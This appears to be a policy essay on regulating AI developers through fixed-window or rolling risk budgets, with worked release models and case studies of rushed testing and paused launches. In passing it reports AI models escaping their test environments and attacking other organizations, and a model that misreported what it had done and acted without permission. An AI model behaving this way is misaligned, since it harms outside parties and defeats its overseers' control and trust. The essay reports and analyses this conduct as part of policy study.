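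OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Its head of safety systems said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The evaluation group METR supports part of the insiders' account on the record. It received an early version of another model, GPT-4.5, a week before the model's release in February 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. Hurried assessors of a risk budget could likewise underestimate a model's risk.

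A week could be too short even if OpenAI is right about automation. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Suppose testers have the same chance of finding such a capability every day, and need 60 days on average. They would find it 95% of the time in six months but only 11% of the time in a week. If automation made them five times as fast, they would find it in a week 44% of the time. To match the old six months, they would have to be about 26 times as fast.

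Outsiders sometimes had no time to check the safety results, or object to them, before a launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that OpenAI launched Deep Research, a research tool, on 2 February 2025 and GPT-4.1 on 14 April, both without first publishing a safety report. A late report doesn't mean that the tests were short.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety rules that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. A binding risk budget would rule this out, because a rival's recklessness would not increase the risk that other developers were allowed to take.

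All of these cases involve OpenAI, and many of the details come from anonymous people who were unhappy with what they saw. People have little reason to contact a journalist about a launch that allowed plenty of time for testing. The reports are good evidence that pressure from a release date or a rival can shorten testing, but they can't show how often this happens, or whether OpenAI is worse than companies whose staff talk less.

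### A warning about security in 2026

In a more recent case, the rush to release models affected the safety of the tests themselves. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company wasn't properly securing and monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organizations. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

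No one can know whether slower tests would have prevented the attacks, but OpenAI's own account supports the employees on one point. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had previously focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not monitored every test and training run in which models could use tools.

The danger in this case arose before any release. If a regulator counted risk only when a developer put a model on sale, a developer hurrying to finish its tests before the window closed could create a lot of uncounted risk. The AI Futures Project's monthly threshold covers all of a company's operations, so this risk would count toward it, at least in principle.

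Staff at Anthropic as well as OpenAI have made similar complaints. In November 2026, The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarized an Axios story in which staff at both companies accused their managers of putting the technology race above safety. These accusations are weaker evidence than emails about a particular set of tests, because they are general judgments about managers' priorities.

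### Launches and training runs that companies put off

Safety concerns have also overridden release dates, including several times in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer, because of security concerns. In the other cases, the companies made the decision themselves.

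In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) of the latest models it intended to release. One reason was that its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Another was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which now needs about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

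OpenAI also put its largest planned run of this training on hold, with no date for restarting. It said it would first use smaller runs to gather more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it would behave as intended. A hold that depends on evidence gives people no deadline to rush to meet, though they may still be tempted to decide too early that the evidence is good enough.

These pauses delayed Astra only briefly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) calls this pace "breakneck". Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October.

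On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The launch had been days or weeks away, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

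This cancellation is the best evidence that even a company with a record of hurried testing will sometimes give up a launch date. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, and a day after the cancellation Wheatley (2026) reported on a cheaper new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*. A developer with nothing else to sell that autumn might have decided differently.

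The decision is also compatible with the earlier reports, since a deadline can shorten the tests even if a bad enough result can still cancel the launch. However, shorter tests are less likely to produce such a result. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults showed up in time, but a fault that takes two months to find would probably not have stopped a launch after one week of testing.

By shelving the model, OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from it. The decision would have been harder if OpenAI had also been about to lose an unused risk allowance on 31 October. We can't tell from this case how much more incentive the company would have needed to release the model.

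### Anthropic's delay until January

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his two main purposes for the delay, which were to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights (the files that someone would need to steal to copy it). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident or concern prompted the decision.

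Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of its length, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues during the delay, so much of its progress does not depend on the training run.

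The delay could still make the next model safer if Anthropic uses the time well, since better security in January is useful whether or not capabilities arrive later. But the delay is weak evidence of how much risk a company would give up under a budget.

The pause also has a date attached. "At least" makes January the earliest month for the restart but doesn't commit Anthropic to restarting then. But if the security work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will face the same choice as a company with a launch date, and its staff and computing power will be ready to go. Outsiders also can't easily check what the pause consists of. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, a whistleblower would probably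 expose a sham.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day waiting period before using each new model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that this would do more than the delay if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, pushing back the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Unlike the January date, which applies once, the waiting period restarts with each model, so it has no common closing date.

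Competition may encourage caution as well as haste. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's responsible practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice after a few candidates do this. He has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures. He also accepts that commercial competition can produce a race to the bottom.

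### The European deadline of August 2025

The closest AI developers have come to facing an expiring allowance is a deadline in the EU's AI Act. New duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers had two more years to comply for models they had put on the European market before then, but had to comply immediately for models released from that date. This gave them a reason to finish models by the end of July.

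Some of the best-known releases of that summer came just too late for the exemption. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, an update to an earlier model, on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If either company had cared much about the exemption, it would have had a strong reason to launch a week earlier. xAI released Grok 4 in July, but one launch isn't evidence of a rush.

The extra two years were probably worth little to large developers. The models they planned to release after the deadline would have to comply immediately, so the companies needed staff and procedures for the new rules anyway. The European Commission also could not fine them for breaches until August 2026. The insiders who complained about the rushed tests of o3 that April blamed competition, not the approaching law.

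A few famous launches aren't enough to rule out a rush among smaller companies, for which the cost of complying might have mattered more. To check, researchers would have to count releases by month over several years and see whether July 2025 stood out from the rising trend. Models sold only outside Europe would be a useful comparison, because the deadline gave their developers no reason to hurry.

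## A model of AI releases under a fixed-window risk budget

Monthly release counts, which one would use to look for a rush before the EU's August 2025 deadline, can miss the harm caused by an expiring risk allowance. The small example below uses invented numbers to show how.

### One year with room for two releases

Suppose a developer has a risk budget of 1% for a fixed window from 1 January to 31 December, and any unused budget expires when the window closes. Each model it releases adds 0.5%, so the budget covers two releases. The developer finishes one model each quarter. Each model is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to the developer, which learns the value only when the model is ready. Releasing a model worth 2 is a *marginal release*, because it adds as much risk as releasing a model worth 10 for a fifth of the value. A model becomes worthless if the developer doesn't release it in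 the quarter it is finished.

Working backwards from the fourth quarter gives the best policy. A developer with any allowance left in that quarter releases whatever it has. At the start of the quarter, allowance for one release is therefore worth 6, the average of 10 and 2.

In the third quarter, a developer with one release left gives up that 6 if it uses the release now, so it releases a model worth 10 and refuses one worth 2. A developer with two releases left releases any model, because it will still have a release for the only model yet to arrive.

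In the second quarter, using one of two remaining releases reduces later value by 4, and using the only one left reduces it by 8. In the first quarter, using one of the two reduces it by 6. Each of these losses is more than the 2 a weak model is worth and less than the 10 a strong model is worth, so the developer releases only strong models in the first half of the year.

| Quarter | Chance of a release | Share of releases that are marginal | Average value of a release |
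|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0% | 10 |
| Second | 50% | 0% | 10 |
| Third | 50% | 25% | 8 |
| Fourth | 50% | 50% | 6 |

The chance of a release is the same in every quarter, so counting releases would not show that they get steadily worse after June. In the fourth quarter, a developer with allowance left will release anything, but half the time it has none.

The developer makes exactly two releases every year, with an average total value of 17. On average, it makes three marginal releases every eight years. Each year, these add an average of about 0.19% of risk and bring the developer 0.75 in value.

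### Many models and a range of values

The flat count is partly built into the example, since only one model arrives each quarter. A more general version, in which models arrive at random times and can have any value, comes from work on assigning jobs to workers. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) describes the classic form, which Derman, Lieberman and Ross published in 1972. In it, a known number of jobs arrive one at a time, and a manager must assign each one before seeing the next.

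The solution also gives the expected value of the job each worker will get. In the release example, this is the value of each unit of allowance. On 1 January, allowance for one release is worth 9.5 to the developer. Allowance for a second release adds 7.5, a third would add 4.5 and a fourth 2.5.

*Non-Parametric Stochastic Sequential Assignment With Random Arrival Times* (Dervovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies the version with random arrivals. Its example is choosing which fraud alerts to investigate when staff have time for only a few. It restates Albright's 1974 result that the best policy is to accept only arrivals worth at least a minimum value, which falls to zero at the deadline. At any date, the minimum is lower if more units remain.

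Suppose models arrive at an average rate of one a month and their values follow an exponential distribution, so that many are modest and a few are very good. Albright's equations then have a simple solution. With s months left in the window and one release left, the developer should release a model if it is worth more than ln(1 + s) times the average value. With two releases left, the minimum is ln[((1 + s)² + 1) / (2(1 + s))] times the average.

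| Time left in the window | Minimum with one release left | Minimum with two releases left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.56 | 1.88 |
| 6 months | 1.95 | 1.27 |
| 3 months | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 1 month | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 1 week | 0.21 | 0.02 |

(Minimums are multiples of the average model's value.)

In January, a developer with two releases left accepts only releases worth nearly twice the average or more. By the last week of December, it accepts almost any release if it has any left. The expected number of releases per week is still the same all year, because the fall in the minimum value it accepts exactly offsets the growing chance that it has already used its allowance.

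That exact balance depends on the exponential distribution. If values are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a developer that may make one release a year is only a seventh as likely to make it on the last day as on the first. If very valuable models are more common than in the exponential case, the developer waits longer for one, and releases bunch at the end. With one such distribution from Dervovic and colleagues' tests, a release is 2.3 times as likely on the last day as on the first. The minimum acceptable value falls to zero by the end of the year in every case, so a regulator looking for harm from expiry should examine which models developers release in December as well as how many.

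### If saved allowance is worth something

Suppose instead that the developer can carry unused allowance into the next year. It will decline to release a model worth 2 whenever the saved unit is worth more than 2. If a saved unit would add a third release next year, it is worth 4.5, even if it expires at the end of that year. The developer would prefer to use its last unit on a weak model only if it valued a release next year at less than 44% of the same release this year.

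Marginal releases stop if every saved unit is worth more than 2. A cap on carry-over weakens this effect. If the developer can carry over only one release and values future years as much as the present one, it makes 0.22 marginal releases a year in the long run, down from 0.38. Some remain because a developer with two releases left in the fourth quarter can save only one, so it may as well use the other.

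This calculation assumes that the regulator doesn't cut next year's allowance to match the savings, which would take away the reason to save.

### If waiting is expensive

A close race reverses the pattern. Suppose a rival is about to catch up, so that value next quarter counts for less than a third of value now. The average model is worth 6, so waiting a quarter for one is worth less than 2 today. The developer therefore releases its first two models, whatever they are worth, and the cap stops it from releasing anything from July to December.

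Half of its releases, or one a year, are now marginal, and all of them come soon after the reset. Expiry does not cause this, because the developer has used its whole allowance by midsummer. Even a milder race changes the policy. If value next quarter counts half as much as value now, the developer always releases its first model and saves its other release for a strong one, accepting a weak one only in the fourth quarter. It then makes 0.63 marginal releases a year, most of them in the first quarter.

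It is unclear how close a race would have to be to have this effect. In a companion paper on racing, Gan models three labs competing for a commercial prize. Each month of delay reduces a lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%, with 0.25 points from ordinary discounting and 2.5 points from the lower chance of winning. A quarter's delay therefore reduces it by about 8%. At that rate, value next quarter would count for 92% as much as value this quarter, and the developer in the example wouldn't change its policy.

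However, Gan chose the strength of the competition to reproduce an assumed racing speed, and the 8% is a share of the lab's whole stake. A single model could lose value much faster than the lab that made it, for example if a rival were about to release a better, cheaper one.

### If a blocked model can wait

The example so far assumes that a model becomes worthless if the developer doesn't release it at once. If models keep their value instead, the developer releases strong models as they arrive and holds the weak ones until it knows whether it will need the allowance.

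Each quarter's model is either strong or weak, so there are 16 equally likely sequences for the year. In five of them, the developer gets at most one strong model, and on 31 December it uses its leftover allowance to release weak models it has kept. In another five, it gets three or four strong models, releases two and holds the rest until 1 January. In the remaining six, it gets exactly two strong models, and there is no rush of releases just before or after the reset.

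That first year still averages 0.38 marginal releases, but now they all come on its last day. This looks much more like the federal spending surge, and counting releases would reveal it. The queue at the reset resembles a problem with limits on how often a user may contact a web server. Appwrite, a software company, explains that when all counters reset at the same moment, every blocked user can try again at once and the retries pile up.

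A developer can use the wait for more testing, so a queue of strong models isn't necessarily dangerous. But several developers with the same reset date could all release on the same day, leaving outside assessors and security teams less time for each model.

### Two allowances in two days

A fixed window lets a developer use one year's allowance just before a reset and the next year's just after it, which a rolling window prevents. If the developer has enough models ready to incur a 1% risk of catastrophe on 31 December and another 1% on 1 January, the risk over the two days is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

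Shorter windows create more of these opportunities, since a monthly fixed window resets twelve times a year. If three companies each had a risk allowance of 1% a month, and each used one month's allowance the day before a reset and the next month's the day after it, the total risk over the two days would be about 5.9%.

Bunching releases is harmful because it removes the chance to learn between them. If each release had a fixed probability of causing a catastrophe, independent of the others, four releases in two days would be just as dangerous as four over two years. But a developer that releases two models in June may discover by September that its tests miss a dangerous ability, and it can then change its plans for the next two. It can't make that change if all four come out within two days.

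### What each window rule costs

The same example allows a rough comparison of rules. The averages below are for a developer that follows its best policy and values future quarters as much as the present one, and whose models can't wait. The last column is for a developer with enough models ready to use all its allowance.

| Rule | Strong releases a year | Marginal releases a year | Average risk a year | Most risk in two days |
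|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, allowance expires | 1.63 | 0.38 | 1.00% | 2.0% |
| Fixed window, one release may carry over | 1.78 | 0.22 | 1.00% | 2.5% |
| Rolling window of four quarters | 1.45 | 0 | 0.73% | 1.0% |
| Fixed window, with a duty to refuse marginal releases | 1.63 | 0 | 0.81% | 2.0% |

**Rolling windows.** Under the rolling rule, a developer never releases a weak model, because each release uses up part of its allowance for a full year. Even when the whole allowance is free, releasing a weak model reduces the value of later releases by about 2.7, which is slightly more than the 2 it adds. If the developer counted value next quarter at less than about 83% of value now, it would start releasing weak models too.

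The rolling rule also blocks some strong models. If the developer releases two models in consecutive quarters, it has to turn down any model that arrives in the next two quarters. Average risk is lower partly because of this extra strictness. A regulator could raise the limit to compensate, but that would allow more risk within two days.

A rolling window can also make a cluster of releases recur a year later. If a developer makes two releases in one week of March, it gets both units back in the same week the next year, when it may have several models ready to release. Its total over any twelve months still can't exceed the limit.

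US air pollution regulators have some experience with the choice. A factory can avoid a stricter permit review by accepting a limit on its production. The US Environmental Protection Agency says in *Time Frames for Determination of Applicability to New Source Review* (1986) that such limits should generally cover a month at most, since an annual average may delay action against a violation. A factory that can't work with a monthly limit may use a year-long one, but must show that it complied over every period of 365 consecutive days.

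Rasnic (1992), in *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit*, adds that a factory should get this flexibility only if its production varies substantially and unpredictably. A printer can usually predict a rush of Christmas cards, so the regulator might set a higher limit for those months instead. Rasnic also recommends interim limits for the first year, when a rolling window has no earlier record to count. A new AI regulator would face that problem with every developer.

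**Carry-over.** In the example, carry-over lets the developer make more strong releases for the same average risk, but it also allows a larger burst. A developer that starts the year with enough budget for three releases could make them all on 31 December and two more the next day, for a total risk of about 2.5%. Without a cap on savings, a developer that used none of its budget for five years would have 5% saved, which it could use in a single week.

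The models it held back might make such a week more likely. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry that if an international agreement to slow AI left a lot of computing power unused, a very fast takeoff could follow when the agreement ended.

The effects of catching up are more mixed in Gan's model. After a pause, a lab has more computing power and passes through later stages faster, so it spends less time with each dangerous model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that begins after about month 13 raises it. But this assumes that the danger of advancing grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows faster than that, catching up could add risk.

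**Gradual refills.** A regulator could let the allowance build up gradually instead of granting it all on one date. Web engineers call a version of this the leaky bucket. Desgats explains in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that the bucket's capacity sets the largest burst it will let through. For AI, an allowance might grow by a twelfth of 1% each month, up to a maximum of 0.5%. No developer could then incur much more than 0.5% risk in two days, or more than 1.5% in a year.

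This has no reset, but a developer can still lose allowance by waiting. After six quiet months the allowance stops growing, so each further day of delay loses only a day's growth. The pressure to use it is therefore weaker than on 31 December. Desgats notes that the average rate and the permitted burst can be hard to choose.

Cloudflare, the company Desgats describes, adopted an approximation of a rolling window that uses fewer computing resources. It counts requests in the current minute and adds a share of the previous minute's total, which shrinks as the current minute passes. If a user made 42 requests in the last minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one, the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18, or 49.5. This works well for millions of small requests but would be a poor way to count AI releases. Suppose a developer used its whole 1% risk budget on 31 December. By 1 July, the formula would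 count only half of that and permit another 0.5%, which would bring the true total over the previous twelve months to 1.5%. With only a few releases a year, a regulator can record the date of each one instead.

Aviation regulators limit flight hours over several windows at once. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FTL.210 Flight times and duty periods* limits aircrew to 900 flight hours in a calendar year, 1,000 in any 12 consecutive months and 100 in any 28 days. Without the 12-month limit, a pilot could fly 100 hours every 28 days from July to the following June, for a total of about 1,300 hours in 12 months but only about 650 in each calendar year. The US limits in eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* have no calendar-year limit and allow 1,000 hours in any 365 days and 100 in any 672 hours (28 days).

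An AI regulator could similarly keep an annual budget for planning and add a limit of, say, 0.5% in any 30 days. A developer could then incur at most 0.5% risk around a reset, rather than 2%. The limit wouldn't stop the developer from using its last 0.5% on a weak model in December.

### Holding a lab at a risk ceiling

A risk ceiling has no balance to use up. Gan's model shows how one might work in practice. The hazard at any moment is

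hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard of the current model before any protection, k is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. When the hazard reaches the ceiling c, the lab chooses the pace that keeps it there, which is (c × e^S − h) / k. It slows down just enough to comply and moves the computing power it saves into safety research. As S grows, the lab can speed up again. If the state hazard alone is above the ceiling, no pace complies, not even a complete stop.

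In Gan's main scenario, the ceiling on the whole industry's hazard is 0.0492 a month. At full speed, the hazard starts at 0.0047, less than a tenth of the ceiling, and passes it after 13.1 months. An expiring annual budget of the same size would be 12 × 0.0492, or about 0.59. By Gan's equations, the industry would have used only about 0.16 by the end of the first year. Unlike the ceiling, the budget would let companies use the remainder, almost three-quarters of the total, just as their models were becoming much more dangerous.

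But a lab that slows only enough to comply is treating the limit as a target. If the industry stayed at the ceiling from month 13.1 until month 30, its total hazard would reach about 1.03, which is a 64% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan assumes this minimal response to simulate the rule, so the simulation is not evidence that real labs would do the same. They might leave a margin for error, or find a way to stay under the ceiling without slowing.

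The ceiling also makes the length of the delay uncertain. Gan's industry finishes a year late if safety research works as well as the scenario assumes. Some milestones come 25 months late if the research is half as productive, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the effect of a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise. A ceiling can raise the risk because a slower lab spends more time with models that are already dangerous.

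A ceiling on the rate of added risk fits poorly with releases that carry their risk all at once. At an even rate of 1% a year, a developer would have to take six months to roll out a release that adds 0.5%, perhaps by giving access to a few more customers at a time. A gradual rollout may be wise for some models but may be impossible for those whose files anyone can download.

### A duty to go below the limit

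None of these rules gives a developer a reason to reduce a risk that already fits within its limit. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost the developer in the example 0.5 and cut a release's risk from 0.5% to 0.3%. In March, the saved 0.2% might help make room for another release. In December, if the saved 0.2% is about to expire, it is worth nothing to the developer, so the developer skips the test.

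A regulator could require developers to reduce risk further whenever the benefit justifies the burden, even if they are below the limit. British safety law imposes a similar duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". If the regulator values avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000 on the same scale, cutting the chance by 0.2 percentage points is worth 2. The developer must then run the test in December as well as in March. It must also refuse to release a model worth 2 that carries a 0.5% risk, because the expected loss is 5.

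This duty addresses marginal releases directly, whatever the window. But someone has to put a value on avoiding a catastrophe and decide how much extra testing is reasonable. The developer usually knows more than the regulator about what a test would cost and what a model is worth, and it has a reason to exaggerate both. The duty also doesn't prevent a developer from using one year's allowance just before a reset and the next year's just after, so it works best alongside a limit rather than in place of one.

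### Where risk differs from money

The example treats risk allowance like an agency's budget. There are four reasons to doubt that it is.

A model continues to pose risk after its release, so a December release, unlike a September contract, may use up part of next year's allowance. This could remove the incentive to rush. In the example, next year's second release is worth 7.5 to the developer. If losing part of next year's allowance reduces that value proportionally, a December release worth 2 stops being worthwhile once more than about 27% of its risk falls in the next year.

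Gan's scenario assumes that half the danger at full speed is state hazard. If the same were true of a December release, and most of that half built up after the new year, few weak models would be worth releasing. But nobody has measured this split for real models, and a developer in a close race might not care much about next year's allowance.

Counting risk against the budget as it builds up, instead of all on the release date, also has a drawback, because models already in use would take up more and more of each new budget. A developer whose existing models accounted for 0.6% risk a year would have only 0.4% left for new ones, and could be forced to withdraw a popular model or argue that it was safer than the assessors thought.

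**Assessors can only estimate how much risk a developer has used.** An agency knows on 1 September how much money it has left, but a developer's remaining allowance can change without any new release. In the system that Banerjee and Raju describe, software updates the estimate of used risk as evidence comes in. Suppose a developer with a 1% risk budget has used 0.7% by November, including 0.3% for a model it released in March. If new tests double the estimate for that model, the developer has nothing left.

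Imprecise risk estimates could make a careful developer hold back more of its allowance early in the year, just as agencies save for emergencies. If no bad news came, the developer would have more left in December. So the imprecision weakens the analogy less than it first seems to, and may even strengthen it.

If a release adds a 0.5% risk on its first day and nothing goes wrong, the developer might ask for the 0.5% back, an issue that doesn't arise with money. The regulator should refuse, because if it refunded every release that turned out well, the developer could make four or forty releases a year without appearing to use any of its budget until a catastrophe happened.

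A regulator could avoid some of this by limiting a countable quantity. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing power and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much goes to making models more capable. Outside auditors would check the figures. Dean and Larsen expect companies to look for loopholes, such as labelling capability research as something else, and think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is far more precise than any estimate of catastrophic risk, but computing power doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is.

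**Developers can press assessors to lower the risk estimate.** A $5 million contract uses $5 million of an agency's budget, however much is left. But if a developer has 0.3% of risk left in its budget and a model that seems to carry 0.5%, it has a strong reason to persuade the assessors that the right figure is 0.3%. The release would then fit the budget, and outsiders could not easily tell that anything was wrong.

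This pressure is greatest when allowance is scarce, so it is almost the opposite of a year-end surge. In the example, a developer that has made both its releases by the end of June would gain 8 if it had room for another. It could make that room by having the first two reassessed at 0.25% each. A rule that allows carry-over would increase the reward for a lower estimate, because the estimate would also be useful next year.

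Averaging several assessors' estimates, as the AI Futures Project suggests, makes it harder for a developer to gain by winning over just one. Regulators could also hide a developer's remaining allowance from assessors and check whether estimates tend to fall just below it. Neither step would be foolproof, since a developer can tell an assessor what estimate it needs.

**Developers bear part of the harm.** An official who wastes money in September usually loses nothing personally. An AI catastrophe would also destroy the developer, so the developer might leave its allowance unused out of self-interest. In the example, it would refuse to release a model worth 2 if its own expected loss were more than 2. At a 0.5% risk, it would need to have more than 400 to lose, or about 23 years of releases worth 17 a year.

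A developer that valued its future at 300 would expect to lose 1.5 and would release the model. If it had two rivals with as much to lose, the expected loss to all three would be 4.5, so they would do better to agree not to make such releases. Gan's paper on racing centres on this problem. Under a common rule, the three labs would accept another month of delay if it cut their total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab racing on its own would require a cut of 8.3 points, because it ignores its rivals' losses and fears losing the prize.

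Even the common rule in that model counts only the labs' own losses. If the public stood to lose 100 times as much as the three labs combined, the marginal release would cause expected harm of about 450 and be worth 2 to its developer.
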